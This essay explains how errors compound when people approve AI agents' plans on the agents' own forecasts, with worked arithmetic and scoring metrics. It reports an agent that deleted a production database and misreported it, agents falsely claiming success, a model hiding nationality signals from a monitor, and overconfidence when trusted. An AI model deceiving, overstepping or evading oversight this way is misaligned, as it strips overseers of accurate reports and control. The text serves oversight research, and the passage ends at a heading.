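# Approving AI plans on the AI's own forecasts: how errors compound and how to measure them

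## What it means to approve a plan on the planner's own forecast

Plan approval is a way of supervising an AI system that can act on its own. The system proposes a plan and proceeds only if a person approves it. In many versions the system also predicts what the plan will lead to, and the person bases the decision largely on that prediction. Coding assistants already work roughly like this, and researchers have proposed stricter forms as a safeguard for much more capable systems.

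Suppose an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out work in many steps, asks for permission to change a company's customer database. It plans to merge two tables of customer details into one and delete the old tables, and it predicts that no records will be lost. An engineer must approve or reject the plan. This case is invented, but real ones resemble it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a 2025 news report of a coding agent that wiped a production database (the live one a business runs on) and then gave a false account of what had happened.

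The engineer may see the action, the plan, the predicted result, or all of them. The action is the exact command. The plan is the order of steps and their purpose: copy the data across, compare the copies, switch the website to the new table, delete the old ones. An engineer can look up what the command does and check that the plan makes sense, for instance that a backup comes before the deletion. The predicted result is much harder to check beforehand because it depends on facts that appear in neither the command nor the plan. Another program may write to the old tables while the copy runs, or some records from 2009 may hold dates in a format that the new table rejects. A rehearsal on a copy of the database can reveal some of these problems, but not those that arise only while customers are placing orders. If the prediction is a probability, even the outcome shows little about whether it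 was sound. An agent's estimate of a 98 percent chance of no loss may have been reasonable even if records then disappear.

### The basic terms

The AI system is the *planner*. It proposes the plan and supplies the *forecast*, a stated probability or estimate of what will happen if someone carries the plan out. The engineer is the *reviewer*. A *harmful plan* is one that the reviewer would reject if she knew its real consequences, so whether a plan is harmful depends on what she and her employer care about.

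A *miss* is a harmful plan that the reviewer approves, and a *false alarm* is a harmless plan that the reviewer rejects. Suppose the agent submits 1,000 changes in a year, 20 of them harmful, and the engineer stops 15 of the 20 while approving everything else. Only 5 of her 1,000 decisions are wrong, but her miss rate is 5 in 20, or 25 percent, because the miss rate counts only the harmful plans. The miss rate can also mislead when taken alone, since an engineer who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero and 980 false alarms. A forecast that makes a harmful plan look safe is also a miss.

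*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated planner gives changes a 2 percent chance of losing records, about 2 in 100 of those changes do lose some. *Discrimination* is the ability to score good plans higher than bad ones. A planner can be calibrated without being able to discriminate. If 2 percent of all changes lose records, a planner that gives every change a 2 percent chance is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone decide which changes to stop.

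*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it, or to overlook what the machine does not flag. The engineer shows this bias if a test log in front of her has two different record counts and she approves the plan anyway because the forecast was reassuring. She also shows it if she never opens the invoice table because the forecast did not mention invoices. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the human oversight required by the EU AI Act includes vigilance against automation bias.

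### Tool AI and the consequences nobody mentions

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky made a much-debated case for AI that plans and predicts but leaves the acting to people. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and his *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, a nonprofit that worked on giving future superhuman AI goals in harmony with human ones. He complained that the institute had neglected "tool" AI, which he considered safer than an "agent". An agent works out which action would score best on some measure and then executes it. A tool does the same calculation but only reports the action, along with the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause and other high-scoring actions. Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which scores routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver free to choose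 another.

Karnofsky gave two arguments for the proposal. First, the tool is instructed to calculate and then display the result, and nothing in the display step rewards fooling the user. It may misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect trickery from it. Second, he wrote that complex plans usually fail without feedback loops, and a tool lets people look, ask and adjust before they commit to anything. In a later exchange he described the procedure. The program computes a policy, prints it, and uses a fixed method to answer questions such as "What will be its effect on ___?" People tweak the program until the policy looks safe, carry the policy out by other means, and automate further only after a run of good results. The planner makes the forecast throughout, because the program uses the same model of the world to pick the action and to answer questions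 about it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, allowed that this might turn out to be the best design, but in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) he denied that the reporting step is easy. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the true explanation is a search tree of billions of positions. If a more advanced system explains why a certain DNA sequence yields a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to verify even that the protein folds as predicted.

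Yudkowsky's deeper objection, made in the comments, was that a question about "the effect on X" is about the effects on X that the questioner cares about. He imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A program that has no model of the value of music will describe both plans in the same words. Telling it to report every change to every file does not help, because every action has an enormous number of consequences, and a report detailed enough to catch all the ones that matter would never end. A short report has to select which consequences to include, and selecting well requires a model of what people value, which Karnofsky's design was supposed to make less necessary.

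The objection applies even when the planner is not superhuman. Suppose the forecast in the database case is true, and every record arrives in the new table. The merge also drops a field that marked which customers had refused marketing email, and the next morning the company sends marketing email to all of those customers. The plan was harmful, since the engineer would have rejected it had she known, but anyone checking the forecast against events would mark it correct. A standard list of effects that every proposal must address would help here only if whoever wrote it thought to include email preferences.

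Karnofsky answered that developers of ordinary software face this difficulty all the time. Google Maps does not reason as its users do, and they could not make sense of its raw calculations, but its interface shows them what it predicts and why. Developers built that interface by trying things and improving them. Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is a poor guide to far more complex systems. He said most attempts to explain a recommendation would fail even for the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, which blended 107 algorithms for recommending films. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had decent interfaces for explaining its recommendations. Neither man offered evidence that settled the point.

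The argument from iteration is good when omissions are discovered quickly, before they do much harm. For example, after one email fiasco, the team adds marketing preferences to the report, which makes the next merge safer. The argument is much weaker when a plan has no precedent, or when its damage appears late or is permanent. In those cases, Karnofsky's own remark about complex plans and feedback loops is a reason not to rely on a forecast alone.

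Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, took the objection furthest, assuming a superintelligent system. A dangerous plan would be a long list of dull steps, such as implementing an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician, with no heading that said "kill all humans". People would therefore have to judge the plan by the system's summary, and Armstrong concluded that the skill of summarizing is "nearly the entirety of the problem". People could not fix the summaries by comparing them, because they would not know what was being summarized. Practice on toy problems would not guarantee good summaries of far-reaching plans. That leaves spot-checking, which Armstrong thought was better than nothing but a weak security measure.

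Commenters replied that Armstrong had assumed an opaque machine. Many AI systems of the time stored their knowledge in a form people could read, and simpler AI systems might monitor the complicated ones. This reply was fair in 2012 but is weaker for planners that use large language models. Mitchell and colleagues note from several studies that such agents can give reasoning that does not reflect what drove their actions, or reports that conceal failures. But Armstrong's pessimism about spot-checks is less justified for smaller plans. For example, an engineer who compares the records of 500 randomly chosen customers before and after a trial merge has solid evidence about lost records.

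When a reader reposted this part of the essay as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, one commenter raised a further ambiguity by asking whether the prediction is conditional on people carrying out the action or on the program announcing it. The difference can be serious. An engineer deciding whether to approve a merge needs to know whether the company will lose records if the merge runs. A planner that instead predicts what will happen if it shows her the merge will give its worst proposals excellent forecasts, because she is certain to refuse an obviously destructive merge and so no records will be lost.

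Yudkowsky admitted in the same reply that he had tried to define precisely what a human gains by approving an AI's suggestion, but had not got far. Much of the answer depends on who makes the forecast, and later proposals differ on this.

### Who makes the forecast in later proposals

In his 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano left it to a human overseer to predict an action's consequences when rating it. For each possible action, the agent estimates how highly the overseer would rate it after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. An action goes ahead only if it looks good to both, so the quality of decisions is limited by the weaker party's ability. Christiano accepted this limit because he expected mistakes to be mild: careless ratings would produce a sluggish assistant, whereas a wrongly specified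 goal might produce one that works against its user. The overseer can also get help from other AI systems, though the human forecast then becomes partly a machine forecast again. Arbital's *In defense of maximization* describes an overseer who can ask comparably powerful systems for the strongest objections to a proposed action, or moderate an argument between two agents with rival proposals.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) introduces a training method with a similar aim. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for the eventual results of its actions, so the agent can learn multi-step strategies that no person understands. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) rewards the agent only for the current step and adds an overseer's forecast of how useful that step will be later. The forecast must not depend on the actual outcome.

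One of their experiments shows why. A language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Under ordinary training, but not under MONA, the model learned to signal nationality in ways a monitor missed, for example by describing the same finances in a gloomier tone for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. But when the researchers based MONA's approval on the decision a frozen model reached from the rewritten text, the model being trained signaled nationality again.

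Farquhar and colleagues also consider having a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, make the forecast, but rate this as less safe than relying on the overseer's own judgment. Traders might notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a high score, and never mention that the overseer would object to how the agent got it. This is the same problem as in the music collection example, with a market in place of the machine. Under MONA, the agent also still gains by persuading a human rater that an action will turn out well. The experiments used small, artificial settings, and the researchers do not recommend the method for current systems.

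In Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI" design, a separate model makes the forecast. Bengio, a computer scientist, launched the nonprofit LawZero to build it (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that estimates the probability of specific harms from a candidate action. A guardrail blocks the output if going ahead would raise the probability of harm, compared with abstaining, by more than a set threshold. The predictor learns from a fixed body of data, in which most text counts only as evidence that someone made a claim, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. It should therefore have no incentive to influence whether a plan is approved.

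The paper gives a mathematical bound on the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor. The bound is the share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the data equally well, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. The paper argues that both factors are small but does not measure them in a working system, and it describes the data-preparation step only as a set of requirements. The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents that others build on top of the predictor. Someone must also name the harms to check for, because a predictor that the engineer asks only about lost records can give an excellent answer and leave the email preferences unexamined. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate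 goal is a guardrail that attaches to existing models.

In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman (2023) suggested that AI systems should have to ask a human before any consequential action, such as a large transaction or firing someone. Instead of just pressing "Okay", the reviewer would have to understand the reasons, drawbacks and benefits, and the system might have to teach them the background and quiz them on it. This would address reviewers who approve plans without reading them, but it would do less about wrong forecasts. The planner would still make the forecast, and if it also wrote the quiz, a reviewer could score full marks by learning a false account. Schulman called the idea deeply flawed for other reasons. People would push to drop it because it slows work down, and regulators might be pressured to require human approval for jobs that AI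 could do perfectly well alone.

A simpler version of this occurs with current coding agents, where the user approves individual commands or a whole plan before the agent proceeds. The user is supposed to make the forecast. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who must judge the accuracy and safety of each step and foresee its consequences while also trying to get their own work done. When approval requests keep coming, many users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced developers treat the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

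The forecast then comes from the planner by default, even if the planner never stated one. The engineer reads "copy, compare, switch, delete" and concludes that the records are safe. She has assumed that the agent will carry out those steps as written and that they will have the result she expects. Agents sometimes misreport the output of their own tools, so a log entry that the two copies match does not prove that the comparison ran.

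## How forecast errors and review errors combine

An approval procedure has two chances to stop a harmful plan. The forecast may flag it, and if the forecast misses it, the reviewer may still notice the problem. Suppose the reviewer rejects everything the forecast flags. A harmful plan then gets through only if both miss it, so:

*share of harmful plans that get through = forecast's miss rate × reviewer's miss rate on the plans the forecast missed*

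The second factor is the reviewer's miss rate on harmful plans that reach her with a reassuring forecast. This rate can differ from her miss rate over all harmful plans and from her miss rate when she works without a forecast. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) applies the same rule to the errors of nuclear plant operators. The chance of two errors is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. Multiplying the two overall error rates gives the right answer only if the errors are independent.

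### A worked example with 1,000 plans

Suppose 100 of 1,000 plans are harmful. The forecast misses 20 percent of the harmful plans, which leaves 20 for the reviewer to catch. Without forecasts, the reviewer misses 30 percent of harmful plans, so 30 would get through.

If the reviewer's misses are independent of the forecast's, she misses 30 percent of the 20 harmful plans that the forecast missed, and 6 get through. If she instead misses 90 percent of them, 18 get through, even though the forecast is just as accurate as before. Someone who measured the two miss rates separately and multiplied them would have expected 6.

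Even so, fewer harmful plans get through with the forecast than without it (18 instead of 30), because the 80 it stops outweigh the reviewer's poor record on the other 20. The advantage shrinks as the forecast gets worse. If the forecast misses a share *f* of the harmful plans, 100 × *f* × 0.90 get through, which equals 30 when *f* is 0.30 / 0.90, or one third. If it misses 40 percent, 36 get through, and the company would do better to withhold the forecast from the reviewer.

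The break-even point is therefore the reviewer's miss rate when working alone, divided by her miss rate on the plans the forecast missed. It is lower for reviewers who miss little when working alone. If the engineer misses 10 percent of harmful plans alone but 90 percent of those with a reassuring forecast, she approves more harmful plans with the forecast than without it once the forecast misses more than 11 percent of them.

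Real reviewers sometimes approve plans that the forecast flags. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) give a more general formula for people who read breast X-rays with a tool that marks suspicious areas, adding the cases where the tool succeeds but the reader still errs. If the engineer overrides 5 percent of correct warnings, 4 of the 80 flagged harmful plans also get through, which raises the total to 22 and lowers the break-even point to about 29 percent. Even with a perfect forecast, 5 percent of harmful plans would then go ahead.

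The comparison of 18 with 30 also leaves out false alarms. If the forecast flags 5 percent of the 900 harmless plans, a reviewer who rejects everything flagged will reject at least 45 harmless plans. An unaided reviewer willing to reject that many more plans might also catch more harmful ones, so the comparison slightly favors the forecast.

To find out which side of the break-even point a procedure is on, someone has to measure the reviewer's performance both with and without the forecast. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) warn that computer aids can make decisions worse and that common assessment methods may miss this. Their own method used data from 50 professionals who had each interpreted mammograms from a set of 180, both with and without the computer aid.

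### Shared difficulty and copying

A reviewer may miss 90 percent of what the forecast missed because both find the same plans hard, or because she copies the forecast.

The forecast and the reviewer can miss the same harmful plans even when the reviewer never sees the forecast, because some plans are hard for both to judge. Suppose 20 of the 100 harmful plans are hard because the damage depends on another program that writes to the tables during the merge. The forecast misses 19 of these 20 and 1 of the other 80. The reviewer, working alone, misses 19 of the hard plans and 11 of the others. Their overall miss rates are still 20 and 30 percent. Even if the one hard plan that each catches is random, both will miss about 0.95 × 0.95, or 90 percent, of the hard plans, so about 18 harmful plans will get past both.

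Strigini and colleagues write the rate at which both parties miss as the product of their average miss rates plus a covariance. The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for one party tend to be hard for the other, and it can be negative if each party is good at what the other finds hard. Here the product is 0.06 and the covariance is about 0.12, for a total of 0.18. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) links the usual assumption of independence to an idealized setting in which neither party sees the other's output, but the example shows that this separation doesn't guarantee independent errors.

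In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Software engineers had hoped that such versions would fail on different inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, still found clear evidence that extra versions improve reliability, but no agreement on how much.

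Copying works differently. Working alone, the reviewer would have missed only 6 of the 20 plans that the forecast missed. She approves another 12 because the forecast reassures her, which is automation bias. The final count is the same:

| Why she misses 18 of the 20 | Misses when working alone, among the forecast's 20 misses | Misses when working alone, among the other 80 | Harmful plans that get through with the forecast |
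|---|---|---|---|
| Shared difficulty | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| Copying | 6 | 24 | 18 |

We can infer the cause from the totals alone only when more harmful plans get through than the 30 the reviewer would approve without a forecast. If she keeps to her own judgment and also rejects whatever the forecast flags, she approves nothing she would have rejected alone. Shared difficulty can therefore cancel the benefit of a forecast, but it cannot push the total above 30. If 36 harmful plans get through, the forecast must have changed her judgment on at least 6 of them. She may have copied it, or it may only have distracted her, a possibility Strigini and colleagues also raise.

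Below that level, only the middle columns of the table separate the two causes. Amoei and colleagues propose a hospital audit that would fill them in. Clinicians and an AI model first judge the same cases separately, and the hospital counts the cases that both get wrong. It then repeats the count with clinicians who can see the model's answers. In the paper's invented example, the model errs on 75 of 1,000 cases and the clinician errs on 15 of those 75, or 20 percent, compared with 9.5 percent of all cases. Since neither has seen the other's answer, this excess comes from cases that are hard for both. Any further rise when clinicians can see the model's answers would suggest that they are copying them.

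Such audits need a lot of data. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a pair if its shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected under independence. A site would pass only if its estimate were precise enough to rule out an excess that large. At the error rates in their example, a pair with independent errors would pass 3 percent of audits with 1,000 cases and 60 percent of audits with 20,000.

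The two causes call for different remedies. If the same plans are hard to forecast and hard for the engineer to review, she needs evidence that makes them easier to judge, such as a rehearsal with live traffic, a list of every program that writes to the tables, or advice from a colleague who knows the invoicing system. Hiding the forecast from her won't make those plans easier. If she copies the forecast, she may already have good evidence that she isn't using, and the remedy is to have her record a judgment before she sees the forecast, as Amoei and colleagues recommend for clinicians. They also cite a trial in which the AI model copied the clinician. Among 58 sampled cases, the model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it answered second, against 3 percent when it answered first. A planner that learns the reviewer's opinion before making its forecast may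 no longer provide a separate check.

Adding a second AI system as a checker may do little to catch errors that are hard for both systems to spot. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a model from the same family as the planner shares its training data and blind spots, so the chance that both miss an error approaches the chance that one does. The argument applies most strongly when the second model is given only the first one's code, without a separate statement of what the code should do. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) found a similar pattern in fake-image detection, where AI models' successes and failures matched each other's far more closely than they matched people's.

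The dependence between forecast errors and review errors also affects where better forecasts would help most. Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with made-up but realistic figures for a tool that helps readers detect cancer. The tool misses 7 percent of easy cancers and 41 percent of difficult ones. Readers miss 14 percent of easy cancers when the tool marks them and 18 percent when it does not. For difficult cancers, those figures are 40 and 90 percent. With nine easy cancers for every difficult one, readers miss 18.9 percent overall. Cutting the tool's misses tenfold on easy cancers lowers this only to 18.7 percent, but the same cut on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1 percent. A team with limited time should therefore improve forecasts for the plans where reviewers' error rate rises most when the forecast is wrong. The gap between 40 and 90 percent does not prove that readers follow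 the tool, since the difficult group may include some especially hard cancers that both miss.

### Many approvals in a row

In the 1,000-plan example, independent errors let 6 harmful plans through, or 0.6 percent of the total, and dependent errors let 18 through, or 1.8 percent. If a planner submits 50 plans, the chance that at least one harmful plan gets through is about 26 percent with independent errors (1 − (1 − 0.006)⁵⁰), about 60 percent with dependent errors, and about 78 percent with no forecasts.

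To keep the chance of letting through at least one harmful plan in 50 at 5 percent, the company could let through only about 1 harmful plan per 1,000 plans. With the same planner and forecast, the reviewer would have to catch about 95 percent of the harmful plans that the forecast missed, compared with 10 percent in the dependent case.

This arithmetic assumes that one miss does not make another more likely. If the engineer wrongly believes that a backup runs every night, she will approve every plan that relies on it. Suppose each such mistaken belief lets five harmful plans through, while the average rate stays at 1.8 percent. The chance of at least one miss over 50 plans drops from 60 to about 17 percent, but misses then come five at a time.

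Whaley and Kelly attribute dependence between operators' errors to a persistent misunderstanding of the situation. Pressing the wrong button doesn't make someone more likely to err again unless they have also misunderstood the situation. They argue that new information is the best way to break this dependence, provided it is strong enough that people do not explain it away. A fresh crew or a long gap may not help if the whole organization shares the mistaken belief. They based this advice on psychological research and described much of it as new and not yet evaluated for use in practice. Still, it suggests that a failed restore test would help the engineer more than a second engineer who has read the same documentation would.

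Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, make a similar calculation for checkpoints within one long task. If each unit of work is correct with probability at least *p*, given that everything before it was correct, then *n* units are all correct with probability at least *pⁿ*. When *p* is 0.95, this lower bound falls to about 51 percent after 13 units. A designer who wants at least an even chance of a faultless stretch can place checkpoints up to 13 units apart, so 100 units need eight checkpoints. If each checkpoint repairs 99 percent of the faulty stretches it receives, the chance that any of the eight leaves a faulty stretch unrepaired is at most 3.8 percent.

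The 99 percent catch rate is an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. For a reviewer who catches 70 percent of faulty stretches, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 72 percent. If the reviewer catches only 10 percent, as in the dependent case above, the limit rises to 99 percent, which guarantees almost nothing. Frequent checkpoints therefore help little if the reviewer at each one defers to the planner's account of what happened.

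### Plans built on states nobody has observed

So far, each plan's forecast has counted as right or wrong as a whole. But in a ten-step plan, the forecast for step six starts from the state predicted after step five. A reviewer who approves the whole plan in advance therefore approves most of the steps based on situations that nobody has observed.

Researchers who build planning systems call the result compounding error. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a limit on how fast it can grow. Let Δ be the largest error a model makes when it predicts one step from a correctly known state. Let *K* be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two different starting states. After one step, the prediction is off by at most Δ. During the second step the old error grows to at most *K*Δ, and the model adds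 a new error of at most Δ. Repeating this for *n* steps gives:

*error after n steps ≤ Δ × (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)*

The model and the real system may have different values of *K*, and the limit depends on the smaller one. The result also covers partly random systems, for which the error is a distance between the predicted and true probabilities.

Suppose a planner proposes to move a website's traffic to new servers in ten steps and predicts the load on the busiest server after each one. Starting from a correctly measured load, each one-step prediction is off by at most 1 percentage point. If visitors' browsers retry failed requests, extra load creates more extra load, and *K* might be 1.2. If the system spreads load automatically, an error fades and *K* might be 0.8. The table gives the largest error possible at any point in the ten steps, in percentage points:

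| | No measurement after the start | Measurement every five steps | Measurement after every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K* = 1.2 | 26.0 | 7.4 | 1 |
| *K* = 1.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 1 |
| *K* = 0.8 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 1 |

A measurement replaces the predicted load with the real one, so the error starts again from zero. Without measurements, forecasts with the same one-step accuracy can be useful or worthless to the engineer, depending on *K*. These are worst cases, and real errors may partly cancel, but some simple systems reach the limit exactly.

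*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) shows how forecast errors compound in a video game where a spaceship shoots at three targets whose bullseyes move from side to side. A model predicts each picture from the one before. A single picture does not show which way a bullseye is moving, so the model gets the bullseyes wrong and everything else right. Its faulty picture then becomes the input for the next prediction. The model was never trained on such pictures, so it makes more mistakes, and within a few steps it predicts that whole targets will vanish. A second model makes the same errors from real pictures but recovers from its own faulty ones, and it remains useful for planning. A high score on one-step predictions is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a planner's ten-step forecasts will be.

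Training a model on its own faulty outputs is one way to produce this kind of recovery. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) tried another, using a model that directly predicts the result of a whole sequence of actions. Planning with this model led to better actions than planning with a chain of one-step predictions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that several remedies help but none eliminates the problem. It adds that a planner searching for the best predicted result may select a plan that looks good only because of the model's errors.

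Language models have the same difficulty to varying degrees. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) compared a command-line agent's explicit predictions of the computer's next response with what the computer returned. The predictions were right 69.9 percent of the time, and 78.3 percent after further training. If a five-step plan needed every prediction to be right, and errors were independent, it would have a 29 percent chance of success at the higher accuracy. The risk is probably lower for an agent that reads each response as it goes, since many wrong predictions do no harm once it sees the real response. A reviewer who approves all five steps in advance can't use those responses to catch wrong predictions.

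*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested longer chains. The researchers trained language models to imitate text-based environments, let agents choose actions inside the imitation, and replayed those actions in the real environment. In three environments with fixed rules, such as a simulated household, the replayed actions succeeded 91 to 96 percent as often as actions chosen in the real environment. In a simulated online shop, where search results vary widely, the figure averaged 67 percent. For one agent, it rose from 56 to nearly 100 percent when the researchers started the imitation from a single real observation, the search results, which were the hardest part to predict.

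Researchers also used the same shop to test forecasts made before an irreversible step. Each agent predicted the result of checking out and went ahead only if the prediction was favorable. This raised the success rates of all seven agents, usually by a few percentage points, but more checks were not always better. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 18 percent of the time without checks, 33 percent with up to two, and 26 percent with up to fifty. The researchers attribute the drop to repeated checking, which pushed the agents into situations the imitation predicted less well.

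Observation helps only if the planner makes good use of it. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that saw only the starting state and looked thirty steps ahead succeeded in 36 percent of trials. Observing the real state and replanning after each action raised its success rate to 52 percent. A planner that looked only five steps ahead gained little from observation, because it could not identify which short path led toward a distant goal. Frequent replanning is unnecessary for some work. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that on well-defined data tasks, agents that planned everything at the start and replanned only when needed were as accurate as agents that planned one step at a time.

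Long plans can also move a procedure past its break-even point. Suppose the forecast misses 20 percent of harmful short plans and 40 percent of harmful long ones, while the reviewer's own rates stay the same. If she misses 90 percent of the harmful plans that the forecast missed, the forecast helps with short plans but does more harm than good with long ones. An average over all plans could hide this difference.

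Asking for a new approval after every step would keep the forecasts short, but it would also multiply the requests, and people who face many requests tend to stop reading them. Measurements do not need a person each time, so the engineer could approve the traffic plan on condition that it halts whenever the measured load differs from the forecast by more than 3 points. The measurement should come from the servers themselves because, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out, a checker who reads only a system's own record cannot distinguish two runs that leave identical records, even if one of them went wrong. In the database case, the two tables have to be compared before the deletion, because even an exact count of the missing records will not bring them back afterwards.

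## Checking whether the forecasts are accurate

Forecasts can help or hurt the reviewer, depending partly on how many harmful plans they miss. A team can learn that number only by comparing forecasts with what later happens. The planner has to state each forecast precisely enough to be proved right or wrong, and the team has to log it before anyone approves the plan.

### Writing a forecast that someone can score

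Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, define a forecasting question by its target, its date, the rule for deciding the result and the kind of answer wanted. "The merge should be safe" has none of these. For the database merge, a forecast that meets the definition might read:

*If the merge runs as written on Saturday night, then at 9 a.m. on Monday every customer record in Saturday's backup will be in the new table with all its fields unchanged. Probability: 98 percent. The database team will decide by comparing the table with the backup.*

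A forecast for the plan "as written" is of little use for a different plan, so the engineer needs a new forecast if she changes a step. The team should also decide beforehand how to score a merge that someone stops halfway.

This forecast would count the lost marketing preferences as a failure only because someone thought to mention fields. A second, broader forecast can cover effects that nobody listed by estimating the chance that, within 30 days, someone files an incident report that the team traces to the merge.

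Loose wording can cause graders to disagree even in exact subjects. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) had AI agents design mechanical parts and checked them with software that measures them exactly. A mechanical engineer then graded 81 of the parts without seeing the software's results. The engineer's grades differed from those results on 14 parts, and 10 of those differences came from a single bracket, whose specification left unclear whether the stated depth included the thickness of a wall.

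The AI that made the plan should not judge whether it succeeded. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), researchers disrupted websites that agents were using. Four of the six text-based agents declared nearly every run complete, but 54 to 85 percent of those runs had failed. One agent submitted a return to an online shop, saw a fake success message and stopped without checking the order. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI now report on false claims of success in the documents they publish with new models.

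Before the plan runs, the log should record the forecast, the exact version of the plan, the model that made it and the reviewer's decision. A team that wants results sooner can test the planner on old plans, but Xu and colleagues warn that the answer can leak in two ways. The planner's inputs may include later information, such as a repair made after the failure, or the model's training data may include the outcome.

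### Brier score, calibration error and AUROC

Let *p* be the stated probability that a plan will go well, and let *y* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score over many plans is:

*Brier score = average of (p − y)²*

A forecast of a 98 percent chance of success adds 0.0004 if the plan succeeds and 0.9604 if it fails. Always forecasting 50 percent gives a score of 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

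The square has a useful property, which Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, uses to train agents. If the real chance of success is *q*, the expected score for a single forecast is:

*expected score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²*

The first part comes from chance and is the same whatever the planner states. The second part is zero only when *p* equals *q*. If the real chance is 80 percent, stating 80 percent gives an expected score of 0.16, and stating 95 percent gives about 0.18. Exaggeration therefore worsens the score, but a planner that gains from being trusted may do it anyway. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), such a gain doubled an agent's overconfidence.

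The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error or ECE, sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 80 to 90 percent and 90 to 100 percent. For each bin it takes the gap between the average forecast and the share of plans that went well:

*ECE = sum over bins of (share of all plans in the bin) × |share that went well − average forecast|*

*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) and many other papers sort forecasts into ten bins. If those bins are equally wide, most plan forecasts will fall into the top one, where 91 percent and 99.9 percent are treated alike and errors in opposite directions cancel. Rodrigues and colleagues used bins that each hold the same number of plans, which avoids much of this problem.

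AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen plan that went well had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen plan that went badly, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every plan that went well had a higher forecast than every plan that went badly.

Suppose three planners each forecast whether the same 100 plans are safe, and 90 are safe and 10 are harmful. Planner A gives every plan a 90 percent chance of being safe. Planner B gives 80 plans a 97.5 percent chance, and 2 of those are harmful. It gives the other 20 a 60 percent chance, and 8 of those are harmful. Planner C sorts the plans into the same two groups but gives the first group a 99 percent chance and the second 95 percent.

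| Planner | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Harmful plans among the 20 it rates lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 90 percent | 0.090 | 0 | 0.50 | 2 on average, since all tie |
| B: 97.5 or 60 percent | 0.068 | 0 | 0.83 | 8 |
| C: 99 or 95 percent | 0.092 | 0.082 | 0.83 | 8 |

Planner A is perfectly calibrated, but an engineer with time to examine 20 plans closely would do no better using its forecasts than choosing at random. Planner C is overconfident and has a slightly worse Brier score than A, but its forecasts would lead her to 8 of the 10 harmful plans. She can also correct C's overconfidence. Once she learns from the log that C's "95 percent" plans go well only 60 percent of the time, she can read "95" as "60", which makes C's forecasts as good as B's. This kind of correction can't improve A's forecasts, because A gives every plan the same one.

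Judging a Brier score also requires a baseline, such as the score from always forecasting the average rate of safe plans. Here that baseline is 0.090, so B's 0.068 is good. If 99 percent of the plans were safe, the baseline would be 0.0099, and 0.068 would be terrible.

### How well AI systems forecast public events

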